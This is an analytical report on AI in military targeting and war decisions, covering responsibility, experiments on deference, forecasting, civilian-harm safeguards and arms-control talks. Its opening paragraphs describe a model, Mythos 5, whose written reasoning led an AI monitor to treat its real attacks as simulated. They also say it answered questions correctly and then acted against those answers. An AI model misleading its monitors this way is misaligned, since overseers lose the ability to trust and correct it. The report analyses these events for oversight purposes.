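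The results are more relevant to language models used in a headquarters, such as the Claude model that reportedly drafts legal justifications within Maven. Such a model could do harm through biased reasoning, without breaking into anything, if it treated doubtful evidence as sufficient because its task was to produce a justification.

Such a justification might also mislead the person who reviews it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses another AI model to look for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human lawyers may be harder to mislead than a monitoring program, but nobody has published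 an equivalent test on them. An armed force could run one by giving legal reviewers the same flawed nominations with and without the software's justification, and comparing how often they catch the flaws.

Asking the system about its own recommendation would be an unreliable check. Mythos 5 often answered a direct question correctly and then attacked anyway, so a targeting model could correctly explain the rule on proportionality while producing rankings that did not follow it. However, Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual results from the incident without the task that had led to them.

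Military training might make a model more likely to mistake a real war for an exercise. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Armed forces also develop their software in exercises with invented enemies, and a model trained in them might be less careful in a war than its users expect. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

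Military buyers could easily face the choice that Anthropic made before the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. One had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. A headquarters that compared two targeting systems during an exercise might also prefer the one that stopped less often. Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake, and later found that a version with more of this training showed less biased reasoning.

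## Does sharing authority weaken responsibility and the checks on going to war?

An officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to check it, regardless of what behavior the software's developers rewarded in training. The officer may fear a court martial, a ruined career or a bad conscience. Critics of shared authority argue that this restraint weakens when operators, commanders, developers and software all contribute to a decision, because each person can believe someone else's part was decisive.

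Suppose one target file in 50 is wrong, and an officer who alone approves a wrong one has a 50% chance of being blamed. Each approval then carries a 1% risk of blame. If nine other people also handled the file and investigators are equally likely to blame any of the ten, the officer's risk falls to 0.1%. The officer may think an hour of rechecking is worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.1%, although the law and the number of victims are the same.

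Dividing a decision can also prevent the use of force. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) recounts how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo while US depth charges exploded nearby, but another officer refused to authorise it. Suppose three officers must all agree to a launch that would be a mistake. If each independently refuses 50% of the time, the launch goes ahead 12.5% of the time. If each relies on the others to object and refuses only 10% of the time, it goes ahead 73% of the time, compared with 50% if one careful officer decided alone.

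### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody meets these conditions when a learning machine causes harm, because neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. He called this a responsibility gap. For example, if targeting software makes an error that no test revealed, the operator may have had no way to notice it, the developer may never have seen the battlefield, and the commander may have reasonably relied on the tests.

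The gap is narrower than this example suggests. A commander who chooses to use a system knowing that nobody can predict its errors can be held responsible for that choice. Often several people have acted badly, but investigators cannot prove enough against any one of them. The Minab strike looks more like this kind of case. Better records and a determined prosecutor could help here, but not in a case where nobody was at fault.

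The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, which she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest a failure takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots took much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, expects the same to happen to the human in the loop, whom others will probably still treat as the main moral decision-maker.

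These two problems would affect restraint differently. In a responsibility gap, nobody has much reason to fear blame. In a moral crumple zone, the operator fears it, but the commanders who set the pace and the companies that built the software have less reason to improve either. Fear could make the operator more careful, but also more likely to obey the software. An operator who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software, while one who wrongly overrides a recommendation cannot. This favours following the software's recommendation, whether it is to attack or to wait.

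Bode argues that agency, the capacity to make choices and act, arises from how people and machines work together rather than from either alone, and calls this distributed agency. Some arrangements leave more room for human judgement than others. An analyst who uses software to sort reports and then reads them has a lot of room, while an air-defence operator with seconds to approve a shot has very little. Bode recommends that armed forces map their practices along this spectrum and decide where a greater role for the machine is acceptable. Such a role may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets.

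This approach draws attention to decisions that people made long before the final approval. In Gaza, the officer who set the rating at which Lavender added a man to the list may have influenced more deaths than the officer who spent 20 seconds reviewing his name. But influencing a death does not by itself make a person or machine responsible for it. Bode recognises that international law is built around human responsibility, so even a complete account of how agency was distributed would leave a court to decide which people were at fault.

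### Divided responsibility before AI

Armed forces often held nobody responsible for failures before they had targeting software that learns. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The captain of the *Vincennes* received a medal for his period in command. These cases do not fit the crumple-zone pattern, because the people nearest the failure also escaped punishment. If officers seldom expected punishment before AI, software cannot have weakened their fear of it much.

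Commanders remain legally liable for their own criminal orders. They can also be liable for subordinates' war crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. When software causes an error, prosecutors need to prove that a person was at fault, perhaps for using the system in conditions it could not handle.

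A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. In a brief in Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks thinks that a state led by an AI error to use force against another will probably have breached international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or it has another recognised excuse. This gives governments a reason to test their systems, but an individual officer may care little that the state might have to pay compensation.

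Software could also make responsibility easier to trace, because it can record what each person saw and when, and what they did next. A paper file seldom shows whether a reviewer opened the satellite image. But records help only if someone keeps and searches them, and the US military has said it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in specific strikes. A log may also record the operator's final click more clearly than the earlier decisions that made a mistake likely, which would lead people to blame the operator more.

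Many of those earlier decisions are made by people whom *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls integrators. Developers build a system and users act on its output, while integrators fit it into an organisation by connecting it to other systems and teaching users what its output means. One of the paper's examples is the Signal group chat in which senior US officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen. They accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number through an automatic contact suggestion. The app's encryption worked, but nobody had asked whether an ordinary phone was suitable for discussing an attack.

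Müller and colleagues note in a 2025 preprint that people commonly blame such failures on either "design faults" or "user error". A useful log would therefore also show who connected the database, who chose which warnings to display and who set the threshold for a recommendation.

### Experiments on felt responsibility

People can feel less responsible even when their formal responsibility stays the same. In the most relevant experiment, published by Salatino and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured caution. The AIs' advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI.

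The same study also used an indirect measure of agency, the sense of having caused an outcome. This measure rose in the morally difficult cases, so machine advice did not simply make the cadets feel detached. They reported feeling less responsible even with the cautious AI. Feeling less responsible therefore does not always lead to more force, and the content of the advice also matters. The cadets knew that nobody would die, so their answers are limited evidence about guilt or fear of punishment.

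Holbrook and colleagues tested willingness to kill more directly in 2024. Participants in a simulation judged whether briefly shown figures were enemies or civilians, decided whether to fire, and then heard a robot's assessment. The robot's assessments contradicted theirs at random, yet participants reversed their decisions in most of those cases and became much less accurate. The participants were not trained officers, and the images were hard to judge, so some deference was reasonable if they believed the robot could see better.

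A non-military experiment suggests that vague instructions to a machine make wrongdoing easier. Köbis and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, paid people according to the dice rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could tell a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie. A commander could similarly ask software for more targets or faster results without spelling out what that will require.

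### Leaders who consult a machine

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, applies the argument about responsibility to the decision to go to war. In *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), she and Steven Miller warn that language models imitate judgement so convincingly that leaders may mistake their output for careful moral reasoning. Leaders may then defer to the machine and feel that it shares the responsibility. Erskine objects that a machine cannot bear responsibility, because it feels no shame and faces no trial or election. Handing responsibility to it therefore leaves nobody to exercise restraint.

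Erskine and Miller stress that the models predict likely text rather than seek the truth, but the argument does not depend on this, because even a machine that reasoned better than any general could not be held responsible for its decisions. Erskine also holds that sharing a decision does not divide the responsibility for it, and that leaders with better tools should face higher expectations. A president whose software can find alternatives to war would then have less excuse for overlooking one.

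Leaders can use a machine as an excuse without believing it is a moral agent. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US and British leaders blamed faulty intelligence for their claims about Iraqi weapons. Intelligence agencies, unlike software, have directors who can resign or testify, but that did not prevent the war. A model's recommendation might be a better excuse because it looks neutral, or a worse one because voters distrust it. No experiment has tested serving heads of government. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that a direct role for AI in decisions to go to war is still speculative, but point out that AI already has an indirect role through intelligence analysis.

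### Advisers, inquiries and legislatures

A decision to go to war normally passes through many people, including intelligence analysts, military planners, lawyers, ministers and sometimes legislators. They could use AI at each stage. An analyst might use it to interpret troop movements, a planner to predict casualties and a minister's staff to summarise the results. Their conclusions could appear to support one another while relying on the same error, as with the reviews before the Minab strike.

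Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that such dependence could also weaken a state's ability to learn from its wars. They cite the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which was able to examine how ministers and officials had reached their decision, and concluded in 2016 that the government had not exhausted the peaceful options. A future inquiry might find that an AI forecast had been decisive but be unable to establish why the model produced it. Officials might also have cut the time for checking forecasts until nobody expected a check. Because models learn from past cases, relying on them may also make a government more likely to repeat what states have done before.

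This is plausible, but people's reasons can be hard to recover too, because ministers forget, protect themselves and give different accounts. If a government keeps the model and its inputs, investigators can run it again with one report removed and see whether the forecast changes, which they cannot do with a minister. So the loss that Erskine and Davis fear would depend partly on what governments keep.

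Secrecy makes oversight harder. Deeks calls national-security AI a "double black box" because people may be unable to explain the system and the government also hides its use. A legislature that must vote on a war because of a classified forecast can question the defence minister but may never hear from the people who know how often the system is wrong. Deeks recommends open reviews after AI errors and contracts that let a defence ministry see a system's training data and limitations. She also advises against replacing people with machines that are no more accurate, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

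Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, proposes an AI oversight body within the decision-making process. Its members would take responsibility for a machine's output, since the machine cannot. An inquiry would then have someone to question, and the members might be more careful before endorsing a forecast. But if they could not delay a decision or withdraw the system, the body would be a moral crumple zone by design, with its members taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

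Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers two of the just war tradition's moral tests for war that seem well suited to machine forecasts. One requires a reasonable prospect of success, and the other concerns how likely a limited use of force is to escalate. Renic argues in a 2025 conference paper of the same title that optimism about using AI to apply such tests is misplaced. One difficulty is that leaders have to decide what would count as success before anyone can calculate the chance of it. In early 2003, for example, a model could have correctly predicted the quick defeat of the Iraqi army and still missed the years of insurgency that followed.

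### Striking first because of a forecast

International law generally forbids states to use force against one another, but the UN Charter preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. Roscini explains that a defensive response must be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary when the state has no other reasonable way to protect itself, such as negotiation or sanctions. The state does not have to try these first if it can reasonably expect them to fail.

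Most scholars hold that proportionality here compares the response with what is needed to stop the attack, so a state may use more force than its attacker did if defence requires it. Unlike the rule on civilian harm, which applies to each individual attack, it also covers the response as a whole. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice refused to judge US attacks on Iranian platforms separately from the larger operation they belonged to. Forty strikes could therefore each satisfy the rule on civilian harm and still add up to a disproportionate war.

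Several scholars hold that a state may strike before an attack begins if the attack is imminent, not merely possible. Under Roscini's strict definition, an imminent attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives. A forecast could help a government respect these limits by showing that sanctions would probably work or that a halted attack is unlikely to resume. Roscini also suggests that forecasting tools could raise the legal standard, because states must judge on the information reasonably available to them.

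The same tools could tempt governments to strike earlier. The legal scholars Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard have suggested widening the legal concept of imminence if machines can predict attacks better than people. Roscini imagines a program that predicts, from a leader's personality, record and weapons, that he will attack a neighbour sooner or later. The neighbour might then claim a right to remove him first. Roscini objects that a probability is not a certainty. He adds that even a certain forecast of a distant attack would leave more time for peaceful measures, making immediate force less necessary. This second objection would hold however accurate the forecasts became.

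False alarms are a serious problem because most crises do not lead to war. If ten out of 1,000 crises were going to end in an attack, a program that detected 90% of those and raised a false alarm in 5% of the others would give nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. The chance of attack after any one warning would be only 15%. A government that struck after every warning would start about 50 needless wars to prevent nine attacks. Even if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, about one warning in three would be wrong.

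Nobody could measure these rates well for real wars. Roscini notes that states have carried out relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in very different circumstances, so a model has little data to learn from. Müller and colleagues also point out that a government that attacks because AI has misread troop movements can rarely find out what would have happened otherwise. It may record a false alarm as a war it prevented, and trust the next warning more. If it waited, it would at least learn whether the warning was right.

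### Less risk to one's own side

Many governments fear the political damage from their own soldiers' deaths. Critics of armed drones have long argued that removing this risk makes leaders too willing to use force. Low risk to US forces also helped the Obama administration avoid a legislative check during the 2011 NATO air campaign in Libya. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end US involvement in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The administration continued past that limit without authorisation, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because US forces faced little danger. The campaign used piloted aircraft as well as drones, so drones were only part of the reason for the low risk.

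Research on drones supports the concern only in part. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in survey experiments that drones had important but nuanced effects on Americans' support for military action. Public support is also only one influence on leaders. Counts of drone strikes are harder to interpret, since governments often buy drones and loosen their rules because they have already decided to strike more often.

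Lower risk can also limit escalation after a loss. In wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with national security professionals, players were more willing to send drones than piloted aircraft, but responded less forcefully when an opponent shot one down. Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he said was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He would probably have found it much harder to call off the strike if a pilot had died.

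Unlike drones, targeting software does not in itself move soldiers out of danger. A ground force that uses Maven to choose its targets can still lose people. The software does reduce the number of analysts a campaign needs, and it may lead leaders to expect a quicker war. The evidence on drones therefore applies most directly when software helps a government fight from a distance, as the United States did when it opened its war against Iran with missiles and air strikes.

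## Can machine assistance strengthen restraint?

Targeting software does not panic or seek revenge. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread their displays under stress, and one Israeli officer trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Software can also compare old and new images of every building on a target list each night, which no team of analysts could do. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that the models behind chatbots could fill gaps in human thinking that would otherwise lead to civilian harm, as long as they supplement analysts rather than replace them.

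Software's lack of emotion does not restrain force by itself, because people decide what the software is for. Lavender had no emotional response to 7 October, but it still marked more men whenever officers lowered its threshold. The case for machine-aided restraint is convincing only if the tools address the specific ways strikes kill civilians.

### Why strikes kill civilians

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) contains the most detailed proposal for such tools. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a US research organisation that had analysed about 2,000 real incidents. In about half the cases in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken civilians for fighters, an error that more precise bombs would not prevent. US commanders there had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target. Even when the target was genuine, planners usually had not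 expected the deaths. They had missed a family indoors, for example, or someone had walked into the area at the last moment. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* later sorted the incidents into 12 pathways to harm.

Many of these people died because the attackers lacked information, which software can supply. Armed forces have already saved lives through better information without AI. The international force in Afghanistan began recording civilian casualties in late 2008, and CNA's analysts searched the records for patterns. They found, for instance, that troops had become more careful about bombing compounds but were still bombing gatherings of people in the open. Commanders then clarified their orders. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. CNA was assessing its own advice and had no comparison group.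 However, similar efforts between 2006 and 2008 had failed because they relied on wrong assumptions about how civilians were dying.

### Four alarms

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four tools that would each alert a person to something the crew may have missed, though each tool would also fail to detect some things.

| Alarm | What would set it off | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
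| Passers-by | People entering the area while the crew watches the target | People indoors or under cover |
| Changes since the damage estimate | Differences between the images used for the estimate and newer ones, such as extra cars by a building | Anything already wrong in the first image |
| Swapped vehicles | Signs that the tracked vehicle is not the one the crew began following | A mistake about the original vehicle |
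| Protected symbols | A red cross or red crescent | Protected buildings with no symbol, including most schools |

The second alarm might well have missed the school in Minab. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for that strike were seven years old. The school was already there when they were taken, so old and new images would both have shown it.

An alarm must also reach the crew in time. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes a US general as saying that AI had cut the time to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The military used this to protect its aircrews, but it could also use it to warn them that children had entered a courtyard.

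Results from the field are scarce. Lewis and Ilachinski mention that Australian field experiments showed that recognising protected symbols was useful, but no armed force has published evidence that any of the four alarms has prevented civilian deaths in a war. The closest field result is Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, which found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, though at that stage Maven detected objects and was not one of these alarms.

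Lack of demand may explain the gap better than lack of technology. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed force seeking equipment because it would protect civilians. The United States came closest with its 2022 plan on civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). In *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) were still urging armed forces to record the deaths, damage and loss of services that their operations cause. Developers need those records to tell whether an alarm works.

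### Looking for reasons not to strike

A program that nominates targets searches for signs that a person or building is military, and it can do this well without ever searching for signs that the target is civilian. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, US drones followed a white car around the city for about eight hours. The driver worked for a US aid organisation, and observers thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military had a process for studying a suspect's movements but none for identifying places that might show he was harmless. A second program could have compared his stops with a list of aid offices.

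The two kinds of tool also need different settings. A false alarm from a checking tool causes some delay, but if the tool misses a civilian site, people may die, so its designers should accept many false alarms for each error it finds. They should judge it by the errors it finds, and never by the number of strikes that go ahead. The tool won't be able to assess some reasons not to strike. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. For example, a lawful strike might split a coalition, and no fixed rule determines whether the strike is worth that damage.

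A checking tool may help mainly by showing reviewers where to spend their time. In the invented headquarters, 50 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong. The reviewers had three minutes for each file and let 40 of the wrong ones through. Suppose a checking tool flags 30 of the wrong nominations and, by mistake, 48 of the sound ones. If the reviewers spend all their time on the 78 flagged files, they have 38 minutes for each. If they catch 80% of the flagged errors, they stop 24 wrongful strikes, and 26 go ahead instead of 40.

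Suppose the checking tool relies on the same faulty database as the nominating program, so it flags only five of the 50. The reviewers stop four, and 46 wrongful strikes go ahead. That is worse than having no checking tool, because nobody looks at the files it did not flag.

This danger is realistic because one system may mark both targets and no-strike sites. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes a map that outlines potential targets in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the map will not outline it in blue, and an officer may take the missing outline as a sign that the building is not a no-strike site.

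Breast screening provides evidence that software can direct human attention well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. This arrangement detected 29% more cancers than the usual two radiologists for every scan, with 44% less reading and almost no increase in false alarms. However, a radiologist still read every scan, and doctors eventually learn which women had cancer, whereas armed forces often never learn whom they killed.

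### What changed after Minab

The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information to the targeting process and tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

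These changes reverse the usual order of work. In the routine that Albergotti's sources described, reviewers used image-comparison software only when they noticed something odd. If the software examines every target first, it can compensate for an inattentive reviewer.

But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a probable school and an analyst agrees, someone still has to change the official entry. Otherwise, anyone who uses the database through another system will still see the error. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

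Public information is the most promising addition because it can contain different errors from military target data. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This could have flagged the school in Minab, which appeared in public listings. But an enemy could register a barracks as a school, which is a good reason to have a person, not software, decide whether to remove the target.

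There are no public figures on how many targets the new functions have flagged, or how many of the flagged targets commanders have removed. The military could test the functions by running the new version on the target list from the day before the war. It should flag the school, and the number of other targets it flags would show whether analysts could realistically check them all.

### What the saved time is for

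Writing for the ICRC in *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023) accept that software could help people make decisions that put fewer civilians at risk, and that armed forces could build tools specifically to protect civilians. They doubt that these benefits will follow automatically.

Stewart and Hinds are doubtful partly because biased, corrupted or incorrect data can produce a bad output, and one program's error can feed into the next. If five programs in a chain are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time. They want people to check each output against several sources.

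The purpose of the software matters just as much. Zhou and Greipl, also writing for the ICRC, argue that AI cannot improve a targeting policy that breaks the law, and may only spread the policy's effects faster and more widely. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armed forces currently use these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible.

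Supporters of the software reply that it saves time on routine work, which leaves more for "tactical patience", the practice of waiting and watching before a strike. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time at every stage. Planners who have not worked through a plan may not understand the situation well enough to question the plan. Software also cannot speed up some observation, such as watching who enters a building over a full day. Old footage would not have helped in Kabul, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

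Their objection does not rule out the benefit. If software reduces ten hours of sorting reports to one, a commander can spend the other nine watching the house or attacking more houses. US forces seem to have done mostly the latter in the Iran war. CSIS describes a tenfold rise in first-day targets, and US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

### Making the human check work

Reviewers need more than experience to resist a wrong output. In a 2023 experiment that Stewart and Hinds cite, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but less than half the time when it was wrong. Several changes to how reviewers work might help, but hardly anyone has tested them on targeting staff, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and security.

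One safeguard is for a reviewer to examine the images and reports without the software's label and write down what the building appears to be before seeing the recommendation. This prevents the label from shaping what the reviewer notices, and it leaves a record of any disagreement. In an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), participants who had to think before seeing advice, or wait for it, followed wrong advice less often than those who got it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs less. In a study of veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that participants agreed less with the AI after recording their own view, whether it was right or wrong. In targeting, that drawback is acceptable if a disagreement leads to another look and not straight to a strike.

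**Showing uncertainty and the age of data** can help reviewers trust only the outputs that deserve it. In a flight simulator study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), pilots who saw how a decision aid's confidence changed stalled less often in icing conditions than pilots who knew only its average reliability. Confidence figures help only if they fall when the system is likely to be wrong. Those of the US Air Force's experimental targeting AI did not. The date of the data is more dependable, but people can ignore it. A 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts, and Pentagon officials reportedly ignored alerts about old target data before Minab. A stronger design would block any target whose data had passed a set age until a named person renewed the data.

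A second reviewer helps catch errors only if the two reviewers do not make the same mistakes. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit, both relying on the same automation, were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction or to miss a problem that the automation had not reported. A second targeting reviewer should therefore start from different sources and not see the first reviewer's conclusion. That requires trained staff, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that already in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

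**Planted errors.** People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Airports counter this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A headquarters could likewise add one false nomination a day to a reviewer's queue. If the software was wrong in one file out of 200 and the reviewer checked 20 files a day, the queue would contain 11 errors every ten days instead of one.

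Planted errors would also let commanders estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, which they can seldom do in a war. If reviewers caught 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimate would be 30%, with a plausible range of 18% to 45%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the system would have to withdraw them before anyone could fire at them. Reviewers might also reject valid targets more often.

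Limiting each reviewer's workload could make target reviews more careful. US rules allow a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides a day. In a small 2015 study, five radiologists missed major findings in 10% of scans at their normal speed and in 27% when they worked twice as fast. If a targeting reviewer needed ten minutes per file, they could review 48 files in an eight-hour shift, and reviewing 1,000 targets in one shift would take 21 reviewers. The limit would protect civilians only if commanders could not strike a target before its file was reviewed. If commanders could waive the limit on the first day of a war, it would not apply when the target list is longest.

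Letting people experience software failures in training seems to make them check its advice more carefully than warning them does. Bahner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 engineering students a diagnostic aid for a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might, though still not completely. Training can also improve the ability to hold fire. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) found that practice at stopping an action already under way reduced the number of civilians people shot in a simulation. But in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants still missed problems when the automation gave no warning. A reviewer would likewise get no warning if the database listed a school as a barracks.

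## Do laws and policies require more than a human signature?

Workload limits, second reviewers and planted errors all take time or staff, so armed forces may not adopt them unless a rule requires them to. Suppose a reviewer has two minutes to decide whether to approve an air strike on a building. The screen shows a photograph, the label "command post", a confidence figure, an estimate of two civilian deaths and a recommended bomb. The reviewer has taken a course on the software and can press "reject". Reading the underlying intelligence would take another ten minutes, and 29 more files are due within the hour.

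A rule that requires only a human decision is satisfied when someone presses "approve". A stricter rule could also require that the person have enough information and time, the competence to judge the software's output, and a real power to refuse.

### US policy

The main US policy on autonomy is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023 version). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with "appropriate care". Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that they must also follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive calls for training and for controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

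The directive's scope matters more here than its wording. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the original 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive treats selection as the decision to engage a particular target, so the reviewer who presses "approve" has selected the building, even if software found it, described it and ranked it first. A bomb that then guides itself to the building is at most semi-autonomous, and the strictest requirement, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding, does not apply. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover the military's use of AI in general.

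A revision of the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article for China's Xinhua news agency that summarizes Washington Post reporting.

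The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and mentions less harm to civilians as one benefit of adopting such AI. It also makes commanders accountable, but does so in a paragraph about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It sets no specific duty for a person who approves a strike.

It also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden "and associated guidance". The accompanying framework was one of the few US rules written with decision support in mind. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained people oversaw it. The framework did not specify how closely those people had to look, so the two-minute reviewer might have met that standard. Trump's memorandum ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex,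 so the public may never see some of the new rules.

Congress has considered rules of its own. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported committee approval in July. But the reviewer already has that authority and lacks the time to use it well.

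### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says that a human should assess the legal obligations, and that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. It also says that states should provide understandable interfaces, train people in the system's limitations and take measures against automation bias.

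This would help the reviewer considerably, but it appears not to apply. The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", and pressing "approve" looks like an intervention. A state could therefore take a weapon outside these rules by adding a hurried approval step. Another government might object that a rubber stamp is not a real intervention, but the draft contains no test for distinguishing the two. The draft was also provisional, because states had agreed that no provision was final until all of them were.

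The draft became weaker in September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the changes came in the last 15 hours of the talks, when the two countries' diplomats also deleted a requirement that systems operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. Tan adds that a reference to ethics was also removed. The meeting had no cameras or civil-society observers. The two countries each brought a team of about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

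The CCW's review conference in November then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal at about two in the morning on the final night was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

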